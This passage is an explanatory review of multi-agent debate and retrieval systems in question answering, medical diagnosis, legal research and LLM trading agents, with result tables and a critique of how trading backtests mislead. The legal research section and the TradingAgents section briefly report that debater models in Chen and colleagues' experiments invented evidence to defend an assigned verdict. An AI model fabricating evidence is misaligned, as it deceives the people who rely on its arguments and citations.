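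Wang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions. In FaithEval, the documents contradict each other and each question has one right answer. The questions in AmbigDocs are about names that several people or things share, so each has several right answers. RAMDocs, which the researchers built, combines both problems and adds irrelevant documents. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for the debate and for a single model call with all the documents in one prompt.

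| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | One prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Debate | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Debate | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

The debate gained 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, where the documents contradict each other. Putting all the documents in one prompt worked especially badly there. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0 percent with no documents, 10 points more than with all of them in one prompt. The debate also beat Astute RAG on FaithEval by 4.5 to 13.1 points. Astute RAG sorts documents into consistent groups and picks the most reliable group.

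Most of the gain on FaithEval seems to come from reading the documents separately rather than from the exchange that follows. Llama scored 27.3 percent with one prompt. Having agents read the documents separately and an aggregator combine their answers raised the score by 10.5 points, to 37.8 percent, after one round. Allowing up to three rounds added another 5.3 points, for a score of 43.1 percent. When Wang and colleagues removed the aggregator and joined the agents' answers instead, going from one round to three added 21.1 points. The aggregator and the later rounds therefore seem to partly substitute for each other.

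Debate used up to about 20 model calls per question, against one for the single prompt, because RAMDocs supplies 5.5 documents per question on average and the debate ran for up to three rounds with an aggregator. Wang and colleagues did not test a vote among 20 answers from the single prompt, which would have made the number of calls roughly equal.

On RAMDocs, even the best result was wrong on about two questions in three. Some of those answers were nearly right, since leaving out one of three valid answers counts as a failure. But false documents remained a serious problem. In a test with two valid answers, each supported by one document, the researchers added as many as three documents that promoted a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46 percent for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. The debate remained more accurate than either, but its accuracy also fell.

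The method also depends on each agent extracting the right claim from its document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tested a related system on conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The system extracts a claim from each document and uses fixed rules to group the claims that agree. It beat single model calls on documents written from templates, but a program using only hand-written rules scored perfectly on the same documents. When more natural wording removed the cues those rules relied on, the system did worse than single model calls. A version with privileged access to the correct information still scored perfectly, so the weak point was extraction.

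Harrow's two profit figures, $1.10 and $0.90, are both valid, like the two birth years, while a forged takeover bid is false, like 1998. An investor would want the agent to report both profit figures and say which one the forecast refers to. A debate that forced the agents to agree on one number would lose that information.

### Debating the search

In Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, the debate begins before any agent answers. Their system, Debate-Augmented RAG, holds one debate about the search and another about the answer. Applied to Harrow, it would work like this:

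1. Search. The system uses the question as its first query and retrieves three passages. They give the reported profit and the forecast.
2. Debate the search. A proponent argues that the passages are sufficient. A challenger objects that none of them covers one-time items and proposes the query "gain on sale of property". A judge chooses between keeping the queries and changing them.
3. Repeat. The system searches again and the debate continues until the queries stop changing, or for at most three rounds.
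4. Answer separately. The proponent answers from the retrieved passages. The challenger answers from the model's own memory, without seeing them.
5. Debate the answer. Each reads the other's answer and revises its own, for up to three rounds. A judge then picks one of the two final answers.

Hu and colleagues withheld the passages from the challenger so that the two debaters would not both simply accept them. In one of their examples, the question is whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The proponent misread the passages and answered Nina, a girlfriend, while the challenger recalled another girlfriend, Jackie. In the next round, the proponent found the sentence saying that Fez marries Laurie, and both debaters agreed on her. The right answer was in the proponent's passages from the start, so rereading them might have been enough without a debate.

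The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six sets. Three of the sets mostly need a single fact, two need facts from several documents, and one has yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and "debate only" is the method of Du and colleagues.

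| Set-up | One fact | Several facts | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither retrieval nor debate | 31.1 | 12.7 | 63.2 |
| Debate only | 33.2 | 20.6 | 66.2 |
| Retrieval only | 45.5 | 20.3 | 62.6 |
| Retrieval and search debate | 45.0 | 22.1 | 64.6 |
| Retrieval and answer debate | 44.1 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| Retrieval and both debates | 45.4 | 29.8 | 69.2 |
| Both debates, all debaters see the passages | 43.5 | 26.0 | 68.2 |

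On questions that need one fact, retrieval added 14 points and debate added nothing further. Iter-RetGen, which alternates between searching and answering without debate, did better still, at 47.8 percent. On questions that need several facts, retrieval alone and debate alone each added about 8 points. The full system added 17, nearly the sum of the two, so the techniques fixed largely different mistakes.

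The search debate contributed little. It averaged 1.2 to 1.6 rounds and ended with fewer than 1.2 queries per question, so the system usually kept a single query.

The answer debate helped most when retrieval had failed. On 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, the two sets whose questions need several facts, the retrieved passages often lacked the right answer. This happened for 338 of the 500 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, and the answer debate raised accuracy on those from 7.1 to 19.2 percent. It happened for 331 of the 500 in HotpotQA, where the answer debate raised accuracy from 9.3 to 17.4 percent, or about 27 more right answers. But it added only 13 right answers over all 500 HotpotQA questions, which implies that it lost about 14 where the passages did contain the answer.

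Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model's memory filling gaps in retrieval. Memory could not fill those gaps for Harrow's new filing. A challenger without access to the filing could only offer general objections, and the judge might prefer a confident guess to the right figure.

Giving every debater the passages lowered accuracy on all six datasets. The largest drop was on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 28.8 to 22.0 percent. This fits the worry that debaters who share evidence make the same mistakes. However, the change also removed the answer given from memory, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from shared mistakes.

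More rounds of debate did not always improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 33.4 percent after one round of the answer debate and 30.8 percent after three. On the yes-or-no questions, the full system used about ten model calls and two searches per question. Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among ten answers based on the same passages, so the table doesn't show whether debate is more accurate than voting when both use retrieval.

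The gains of the two systems also cannot be ranked against each other. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate, and the two systems differ in most of them, including who sees the evidence, what the agents pass on and who decides.

### A panel of simulated doctors

Doctors rarely have all the evidence at the start, and have to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for this task. One language model plays five doctors:

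- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would reveal as much.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

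After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. The design combines a division of labour with debate. Because one model plays all five roles, any gap in its medical knowledge affects all of them.

In the version that Nori and colleagues describe, MAI-DxO gathers evidence by asking questions and ordering tests. It does not retrieve documents such as medical literature or guidelines, so its results are evidence about a panel and the model behind it, not about retrieval-augmented generation.

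The patients were also simulated, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the researchers turned into text exchanges. A separate model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel requested it. If the panel ordered a test that was not in the file, the gatekeeper generated a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model compared each final diagnosis with the published one.

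In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated antibiotic poisoning as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and gave a wrong diagnosis. Dr. Hypothesis, a member of the panel, raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital. The panel asked about sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

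*Science* published a newer study of the system on October 22, 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system works step by step, whereas most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. The 2026 figures come from a Russian news report on the study, Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026).

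| Test | Physicians | Model alone | Model with panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard cases, o3 | 19.9 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| 2026, very hard cases, GPT-5 | 36.1 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| 2026, emergency admissions | 46.8 | – | 80.3 |

The physicians in the first row worked only on the 56 newest cases and could not look anything up. In 2026, physicians could use reference works and the internet on the very hard cases. Without references, they scored 22.3 percent. The physicians came closer to the system's performance on the 325 emergency admissions, which were more typical of ordinary practice.

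The panel accounts for little of the lead over physicians. GPT-5 alone was 42.8 points ahead of them on the very hard cases, and the panel added 4.3 points, or 13 cases out of 304. A different *Science* study also suggests that the underlying model is the main source of the advantage. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on hard diagnostic tasks, including real cases from emergency departments.

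In Nori and colleagues' earlier experiments, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with larger gains for weaker models. For o3, the gain was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. Running several panels independently and having another panel choose among their diagnoses raised o3's accuracy further, from 81.9 to 85.5 percent. The repeated runs added about as much accuracy as the panel itself, but they also ordered more tests.

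Even these gains may not come from argument among the roles. The model working alone received only a short prompt to ask questions and order tests, while the panel was also instructed to track rival diagnoses, look for contrary evidence and watch costs. A single agent with the same instructions might do as well. Tran and Kiela removed much of debate's advantage by asking one agent to weigh interpretations before answering. Nori and colleagues found that when the panel and o3 disagreed, the panel more often sought contrary evidence and changed direction, but they did not test the panel without Dr. Challenger.

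The panel had a clearer effect on costs. With o3, it reduced the average cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735 per case and slightly raised accuracy. In the 2026 study, the system without a budget spent more than the physicians, $5,431 against $4,725. With tighter budgets, it spent $2,241 per case at 80.9 percent accuracy, or $1,303 at 79.6 percent. The equivalent for a trading agent would be a role for judging whether another search or round of debate is worth its price.

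The comparison with physicians has limits. They were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals often refer such cases to specialists or discuss them in teams. The system worked from text and never examined a patient or read a scan. Every very hard case involved a disease, so that test could not show how often the system would diagnose illness in healthy people. The study also did not measure whether patients fared better, which a correct diagnosis does not guarantee. Antipov reports that Microsoft plans a trial at a medical centre in Boston, where patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

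Expert evaluations of retrieval in medicine are less encouraging. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), 18 medical experts assessed 800 answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Only 22 percent of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and retrieval lowered factual accuracy by up to 6 percent. Filtering the passages and rewriting the queries improved results on difficult medical questions.

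### Legal research and argument

Lawyers need both a correct statement of the law and a source that supports it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 questions to test commercial research tools that retrieve from legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43 percent.

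Retrieval therefore reduced errors but left many, at least in the tools of 2024. Debate could plausibly catch some of the rest. If an answer cites a judgment that does not support it, a second agent can open the judgment and point out the mismatch. It is harder for the agents to notice that the search missed a relevant judgment, because neither has it. The 15-model test on Colombian law does not show whether debate helps, because its models voted without debating.

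Courtroom argument adds another difficulty, because an advocate's job is to support one side. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for formal debates, which are structured much like courtroom argument. The system searches a store of 1,000 items from past debates, labelled by type of argument and quality, for material that suits its assigned side. Another component rewrites the opponent's speeches as simple logical statements and looks for contradictions or unsupported assumptions. The system then writes a reply using the retrieved material and any flaws found.

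R-Debater scored higher than other language model systems on 32 debates kept out of the store, and human experts preferred its debates in more than 75 percent of comparisons. The scores covered logic, use of sources and persuasiveness, but not whether a judge reached the right verdict. Retrieving better arguments for an assigned side could make a judge's decision more or less accurate. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, debaters assigned to defend a verdict invented evidence. Anyone using such a system in law would therefore need to test it on cases with known correct outcomes and check every citation against its source.

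## Trading systems that debate, and whether their returns show skill

Trading directly tests premise 5, that a better-supported judgement yields a better action. The first test of TradingAgents, a well-known system that includes debate, reported very high returns, but later tests by other researchers found ordinary ones. Most published tests of trading agents omit details readers need to tell skill from luck. None of the six models tested on a benchmark built to separate the two showed any sign of skill.

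### One decision in TradingAgents

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on the departments of a trading firm. A decision about Harrow would go through five steps.

1. Gather. Four analyst agents work separately with their own search tools. One reads financial statements and earnings reports, another scores posts on social media, a third reads news and government announcements, and a fourth calculates indicators from past prices. Each writes a short report.
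2. Debate. A bull researcher argues for buying Harrow and a bear researcher argues against it, for one or more rounds. A facilitator agent then reads the exchange and records which side prevailed.
3. Propose. A trader agent reads the reports and the result of the debate. It might propose buying $8,000 of Harrow stock at the next opening price, and it explains why.
4. Review the risk. Three agents, one risk-seeking, one neutral and one cautious, discuss the proposal. They might suggest a smaller position, or an automatic sale if the price falls below a set level.
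5. Approve. A fund manager agent, which is also a language model, makes the last adjustments and sends the order.

The first step combines retrieval with a division of labour, since only one analyst reads the filing. In the second and fourth steps agents debate, and in the third and fifth a single agent decides. Each decision takes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

Xiao and colleagues have the analysts write structured reports because details tend to get lost in long conversations. But the bull and bear researchers argue from those reports, so if the first analyst leaves out the warehouse sale, neither is likely to raise it. The two researchers also defend assigned positions in front of a facilitator who picks a winner, and debaters in experiments by Chen and colleagues invented evidence under similar rules.

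In AlphaAgents, a simpler research system from the asset manager BlackRock, agents that specialise in company fundamentals, market sentiment and valuation discuss a stock until they agree. The user can set how much risk the agents should tolerate. In another design, all the agents write their findings to a shared log that is kept from one decision to the next. Later agents can check earlier findings, but any mistakes also stay in the log.

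### Reported returns and later tests

Xiao and colleagues ran TradingAgents on historical data for large technology companies from January 1 to March 29, 2024, and reported results for three stocks. The table gives returns and drawdowns in percent. The simple rules buy and sell based on patterns in past prices.

| Stock | Buy and hold | Best simple rule | TradingAgents | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
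|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2 | +2.1 | +26.6 | 8.21 | 0.9 |
| Alphabet | +7.8 | +6.2 | +24.4 | 6.39 | 1.7 |
| Amazon | +17.1 | +11.0 | +23.2 | 5.60 | 2.1 |

TradingAgents could profit from Apple's fall because it could also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. Xiao and colleagues regard a Sharpe ratio above 3 as excellent. Their own ratios were so high that they checked the calculation, and they attribute the result to a quarter in which the system had few setbacks. At least one other figure in the paper looks wrong. A gain of 26.6 percent in a quarter would compound to 157 percent in a year, but the paper gives an annual return of 30.5 percent.

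Three months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. Wang calculated 95 percent intervals for the Sharpe ratios of 26 runs, mostly about a year long, and they were typically 3.9 wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the record, so for a single quarter it would be about 8. With that much uncertainty, an agent with no skill would score above 3 in about one of every 15 quarters. TradingAgents' scores of 5.60 to 8.21 are too high for this kind of luck alone to explain, so either it had remarkable skill or something about the test favoured it.

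Later tests make it unlikely that these systems have remarkable skill. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. Xu and colleagues add that readers can't recompute the ratio or account for all the costs from the published results. With only a year of data, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

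Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, ran TradingAgents on 13 cryptocurrencies for 1,037 days, from March 2023 to December 2025. Before costs, the system returned 277.7 percent on average over five runs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.19. Splitting the money equally among the 13 currencies would have returned 279.9 percent, with a ratio of 1.14. Almost all of the system's return therefore came from a rising market.

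Pei and colleagues also recalculated one run with trading costs, expressed as a percentage of the value of each trade.

| Cost of each trade | Return of TradingAgents | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 286.5% | 1.21 |
| 0.05% | 211.6% | 1.06 |
| 0.10% | 151.2% | 0.90 |
| 0.30% | 6.0% | 0.29 |

These figures imply that the system traded about 40 percent of its portfolio every day. At that pace, a cost of 0.30 percent per trade offset nearly the entire gain over almost three years. Trading costs also sharply reduced the return of the Market Regime Council, a system in which three specialist agents debate in pairs. In one run, its return fell from 510.2 percent without costs to 89.2 percent at the highest cost.

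These tests used different markets, periods and language models from the original, so they do not show that its figures were wrong. Pei and colleagues were also comparing TradingAgents with a system of their own, so they had less reason to make TradingAgents perform well. But a system that could reliably achieve a Sharpe ratio of 6 should have done much better than equal weighting in at least one of these tests.

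None of these results shows what debate contributed. Xiao and colleagues credit debate with improving performance, but they compared the whole system with buy-and-hold and simple trading rules, not with the same system without debate. Other experiments do isolate the effect of debate on investment decisions.

### Six ways a backtest can mislead

Xu and colleagues examined how fully 18 studies of trading agents and related systems, including TradingAgents, documented their handling of six problems that can make a return look like the result of skill. The number of studies assessed varies by problem because some questions did not apply to simulators and design proposals.

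| Problem | Studies assessed | Full account | Partial account | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information timing | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of stocks | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of configuration | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Market periods | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The last row counts four full accounts, following the review's text. The review's table counts six because it includes the systems FinCon and TiMi. The criterion requires separate results for at least two defined market periods. According to the text, FinCon defined only one, and TiMi's four cases differed by the assets traded, not by period.

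Xu and colleagues found that TradingAgents only partly explains how it handled timing and market periods, and doesn't explain how it handled the other four problems. These ratings measure how fully a study reports its methods, not how biased its results are. For example, a study may have deducted costs without reporting it.

#### Information timing

A backtest must not use information before it was public. Suppose Harrow stock closes at $20.00 just before the company releases its results, opens the next morning at $21.20 and ends that day at $21.10. A backtest that matches news to prices by date would let the agent read the results, still buy at $20.00 and gain 5.5 percent. A real agent could buy at $21.20 at the earliest in regular trading and would lose 0.5 percent.

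Wang measured this effect by testing a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for a day after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or a raised forecast, and shorts it after the opposite. With headlines matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.320% per trade. When Wang replayed the headlines by publication time and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

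The gain came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were matched by date, but lost 8.3 when they were matched by publication time. The rule was therefore profitable only because it traded on news that had not yet been published.

#### Model memory

Even with correct timestamps, a model may remember from its training how a stock performed. Wang asked the model GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero.

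Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes the study *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents' returns fell sharply on data from after their models were trained. The best agents lost at least half of their performance. Memorization of past market data would produce such a decline, but Xu and colleagues point out that market conditions also differ between the two periods, so the decline alone does not prove that the models had memorized the data.

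A model that remembers prices also does not necessarily profit from them. In Wang's tests, showing GPT-5.6 Luna company names did not improve its forecasts. Wang also compared 43 pairs of runs in which agents traded the same period with and without real names and dates. With them, returns were only 1.3 percentage points higher on average, and the agents had more market exposure in 38 pairs.

Researchers can hide companies' names to make it harder for a model to rely on what it remembers about them, although clues in the data may still reveal which companies they are. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* describes BlindTrade, in which four agents score anonymous stocks and a separately trained program does the trading. From January to August 1, 2025, it had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40, with a spread of 0.22 across 20 runs. The system behaved consistently, but every run covered the same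 seven months. Over a longer period, its alpha was smaller in steadily rising markets.

#### Choice of stocks

A researcher who tests a trading system on past years using today's largest companies is selecting companies that did well. The 56 large American stocks in Wang's benchmark, held in equal amounts, returned 40.1 percent in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2 percent. An agent choosing stocks at random from that list would probably have beaten the index.

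Other selection rules can leak future information less obviously. FinCon chose its portfolio from companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a company's coverage during the test period helped determine whether it was included. Xu and colleagues found no backtest that reconstructed which stocks an investor could have chosen at the time, or dealt properly with companies that later disappeared.

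#### Costs and choice of configuration

Commissions are only part of the cost of trading, because large orders move prices and buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. Xu and colleagues found that half of the 14 studies gave some account of costs. One of them, MarketSenseAI, deducted 5 basis points per trade.

A researcher who tries many versions of an agent and reports the best one will find an impressive result even if none has any skill. Xu and colleagues give the example of 12 versions, made by combining four prompts with three memory settings. If the versions' results were independent and their true Sharpe ratios were zero, the best would show a ratio of about 1.6 on average after a year. Picking the best of 60 runs, five per version, would raise that figure to about 2.3. Real versions trade in the same market and often hold the same stocks, which reduces the effect but does not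 remove it.

Running the chosen version again doesn't correct for having picked it as the best of several. FinMem, for example, chose the attitude to risk that gave its agent the highest return in the test period, and then also reported repeated trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio addresses the problem by comparing a result with the best result expected from many unskilled versions. Xu and colleagues found no such correction in the evaluations they assessed.

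#### Market periods

An agent that did well in one set of market conditions may do badly in another. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or more. Strong claims about an agent need results from both rising and falling markets, but a longer test reaches further back into years that the model may have memorized from its training data.

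#### A larger audit

Xu and colleagues chose their 18 studies by hand, so their counts do not describe the whole field. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, fixed a list of 91 papers and a set of questions before coding any of them. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51 percent deducted no costs and 9 percent modelled costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months. Only five papers accounted for costs, used some control against information from the future, and reported how many trials were behind the result.

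Zhang had also predicted that papers that used shorter tests or ignored trading costs would report higher Sharpe ratios, but found no such link. Only 13 papers stated a main Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, so the audit could easily have missed a real link. The audit shows that careful tests are rare, but not how much careless testing inflates the reported results.

### A benchmark that keeps out tomorrow's news

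Wang built a test that deals with most of these problems. It replays three periods of the American stock market: the rise from January to November 2026, the fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. An agent starts with $100,000 and may hold up to 10 of 56 large stocks. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, all public before the close. The software carries out its orders at the next opening price and deducts costs.

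Each model traded each period, in most cases both with real names and dates shown and with them hidden ("blind"). To check for leaks of future data, Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and tested whether anything the agent had seen up to that day changed. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only if the agent made a decision on the chosen days. With fixed days, it missed even leaks that put the next day's return in the prompt.

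The table gives average returns in percent for the blind runs, with three strategies that need no language model.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
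| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 stocks equally | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022, when the agents had on average only 44 percent of their money in stocks. They lost less because they held less stock as the market fell, so the result is not evidence of skill. The same caution cost them money in 2026. Their timing was also bad in 2020, when they had 69 percent in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at the bottom in March and 42 percent at the end of June, after much of the recovery.

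#### Separating exposure from alpha

Wang split every run's return with a longer version of the equation for alpha and beta:

return above cash = alpha + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + an unexplained remainder

The market term is the index fund's return above cash. The other three terms are the differences in return between small companies and the index, between the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 and the index, and between recent winners and recent losers. As before, only alpha could reflect skill.

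Across 91 runs of the six models, no alpha was statistically significant. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return, counting each part by its absolute size.

A single run is weak evidence about an agent's skill, because the standard error of its alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. Alpha would have had to reach about 14 percent a year to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so modest skill could have gone undetected. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1, so the true average, if positive, is probably very small.

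The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of the 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Without skill, a run should on average do better than 50 percent of these random alternatives, and the agents did better than 54 percent. The stocks the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32 percentage points over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

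Chance also makes it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model over the same period, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. A test with one run per model could easily put the models in the wrong order.

#### What headlines added

All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with positive headlines, and they favoured news about earnings and company forecasts, which moves prices most. But positive news had almost no relation to returns over the following week.

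To test whether the headlines improved returns, Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade again without them, and then with each stock's headlines replaced by another's. Each test had 18 runs, each paired with a run that used the original headlines and the same model, period and seed. Without headlines, returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average, with a 95 percent interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 higher. With another company's headlines, they were 2.2 points lower, with an interval from 5.3 lower to 1.1 higher. There was no clear sign that the headlines helped, although a benefit of one or two points a year is still possible.

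Headlines may have made the agents slightly safer, since the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them. Headlines about the wrong company did not clearly increase risk, so the company-specific content probably did not matter.

The agents' reaction to bad news was also mostly a reaction to prices. They sold 31.4 percent of the stocks they held that had just had bad news when they could read headlines, and 31.2 percent when Wang hid the headlines. They could see the falling prices in both cases.

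For Harrow, this would mean that reading the results correctly overnight may not be enough, because the opening price already reflects them. In Wang's data for ten large stocks in 2026, prices moved 0.40 percentage points in the direction of earnings and forecast news within about an hour. An agent that traded after that hour earned another 0.41 points by the next day's close, net of costs, but the gain varied so much from case to case that it could easily be due to chance.

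A real signal can also be too weak to cover the cost of trading on it. *Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey, warns against confusing a correlation between scores and later returns with a return that an investor could earn, and asks researchers to document costs and execution before claiming the latter. For example, Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of each headline's tone had a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But the best-rated stocks changed almost completely every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

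#### What the benchmark leaves open

Wang's agents worked alone, so the results are relevant to premises 1 and 5 but provide little evidence about debate. If prices already reflect the information in headlines, debating the headlines should not help much either. Debate could still improve decisions about risk, or help agents interpret documents that take longer to read.

The benchmark is also a narrow test of retrieval. The agents received a few headlines and could not search for more or open a filing, so it doesn't test whether they could find something like the warehouse gain in a table of per-share items. All the stocks belong to very large companies, whose prices react to news faster than those of small companies. The models were mid-size at most, and each followed a general prompt without any special data. An agent with better information might do better, and Wang recommends that builders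 supply that advantage themselves and use the agent to carry out their strategy.

### Live contests and real money

A live test avoids two of the problems with backtests, because neither the news feed nor the model can contain events that have not happened yet. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live contest called Agent Market Arena. It collects market news as it appears, has financial experts check daily summaries of the news, and gives all the agents the same summaries. A public page tracks the agents' results.

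Live contests also have weaknesses. In Agent Market Arena, four agent designs traded with five language models in August and September 2025, but only in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Xu and colleagues note that one design produced identical results with different models and that the contest gave too little information about how much results varied across repeated runs. Two other live tests, LiveTradeBench and DeepFund, left out trading fees.

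Live tests are also slow and can't be repeated. LiveTradeBench lasted 50 days, and a model released a year later can't be tested live on those days. If twenty agents enter a contest of that length, the winner may have won only because it held assets that happened to rise. A benchmark like Wang's can test any model repeatedly, but only on periods that some models' training data may cover.

Agents have also traded real money on a large scale. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 accounts that users funded with the cryptocurrency Ether. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, agents running on one open-weight model traded 12 highly speculative tokens. The system called the model 7.5 million times, about once every 14 minutes for each account. A successor ran from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Both are useful records of what agents do when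 users set their instructions, but three weeks in such a volatile market is too short to establish whether any of the agents has skill.

Sometimes a live return has little to do with the language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents report on company news and the economy, and a coordinator sets the weight of each stock and the amount of cash. Its simulated brokerage account gained 34.5 percent from March 11 to August 28, 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 percent. However, the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the agents' reports, and its maximum drawdown was larger than the fund's. The system also favours stocks that have recently risen, and Wang would have counted returns from that style as exposure.

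Jia and colleagues tested versions with working agents by replaying past data only. These versions also beat the index funds. But the estimated return was almost the same when the researchers kept the share of cash constant instead of letting the agents' assessments set it. This suggests that the agents' views on when to hold cash added little.

### The industry's case and its doubts

There are reasons to use trading agents besides their returns. Language models can read filings, news and social media posts that older trading programs handle poorly. Xiao and colleagues also argue that agents make decisions easier to understand, because they explain their reasons in ordinary language and leave a log that a trader can inspect. Agents can also follow instructions reliably. In Wang's tests, a single rule about holding cash had a large and consistent effect. A firm with a proven strategy could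 use agents to apply it to more companies than its staff could follow.

An agent's written reason for a trade makes it easier to spot a factual error, such as a mistaken profit figure, but it does not show that the reason led to the decision or that the trade was a good one. In Wang's ordinary runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions, but decisions made without headlines turned out no worse.

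Some in the industry worry that agents may destroy the advantages they find. An article published by the broker Interactive Brokers argues that language models help investors copy each other's strategies faster. If a strategy uses public data and familiar methods, investors will put more money into it sooner and its returns will shrink. Investors who hold the same positions may also have to sell at the same time, which makes losses worse. Since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, firms that use different models could still make the same trades.

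Sury thinks venture investors should read *Profit Mirage* before putting money into AI trading, but doubts they will. Wang advises people who fund agents to ask for an agent's alpha and the average share of its money held in stocks, and to treat a few good months as weak evidence.

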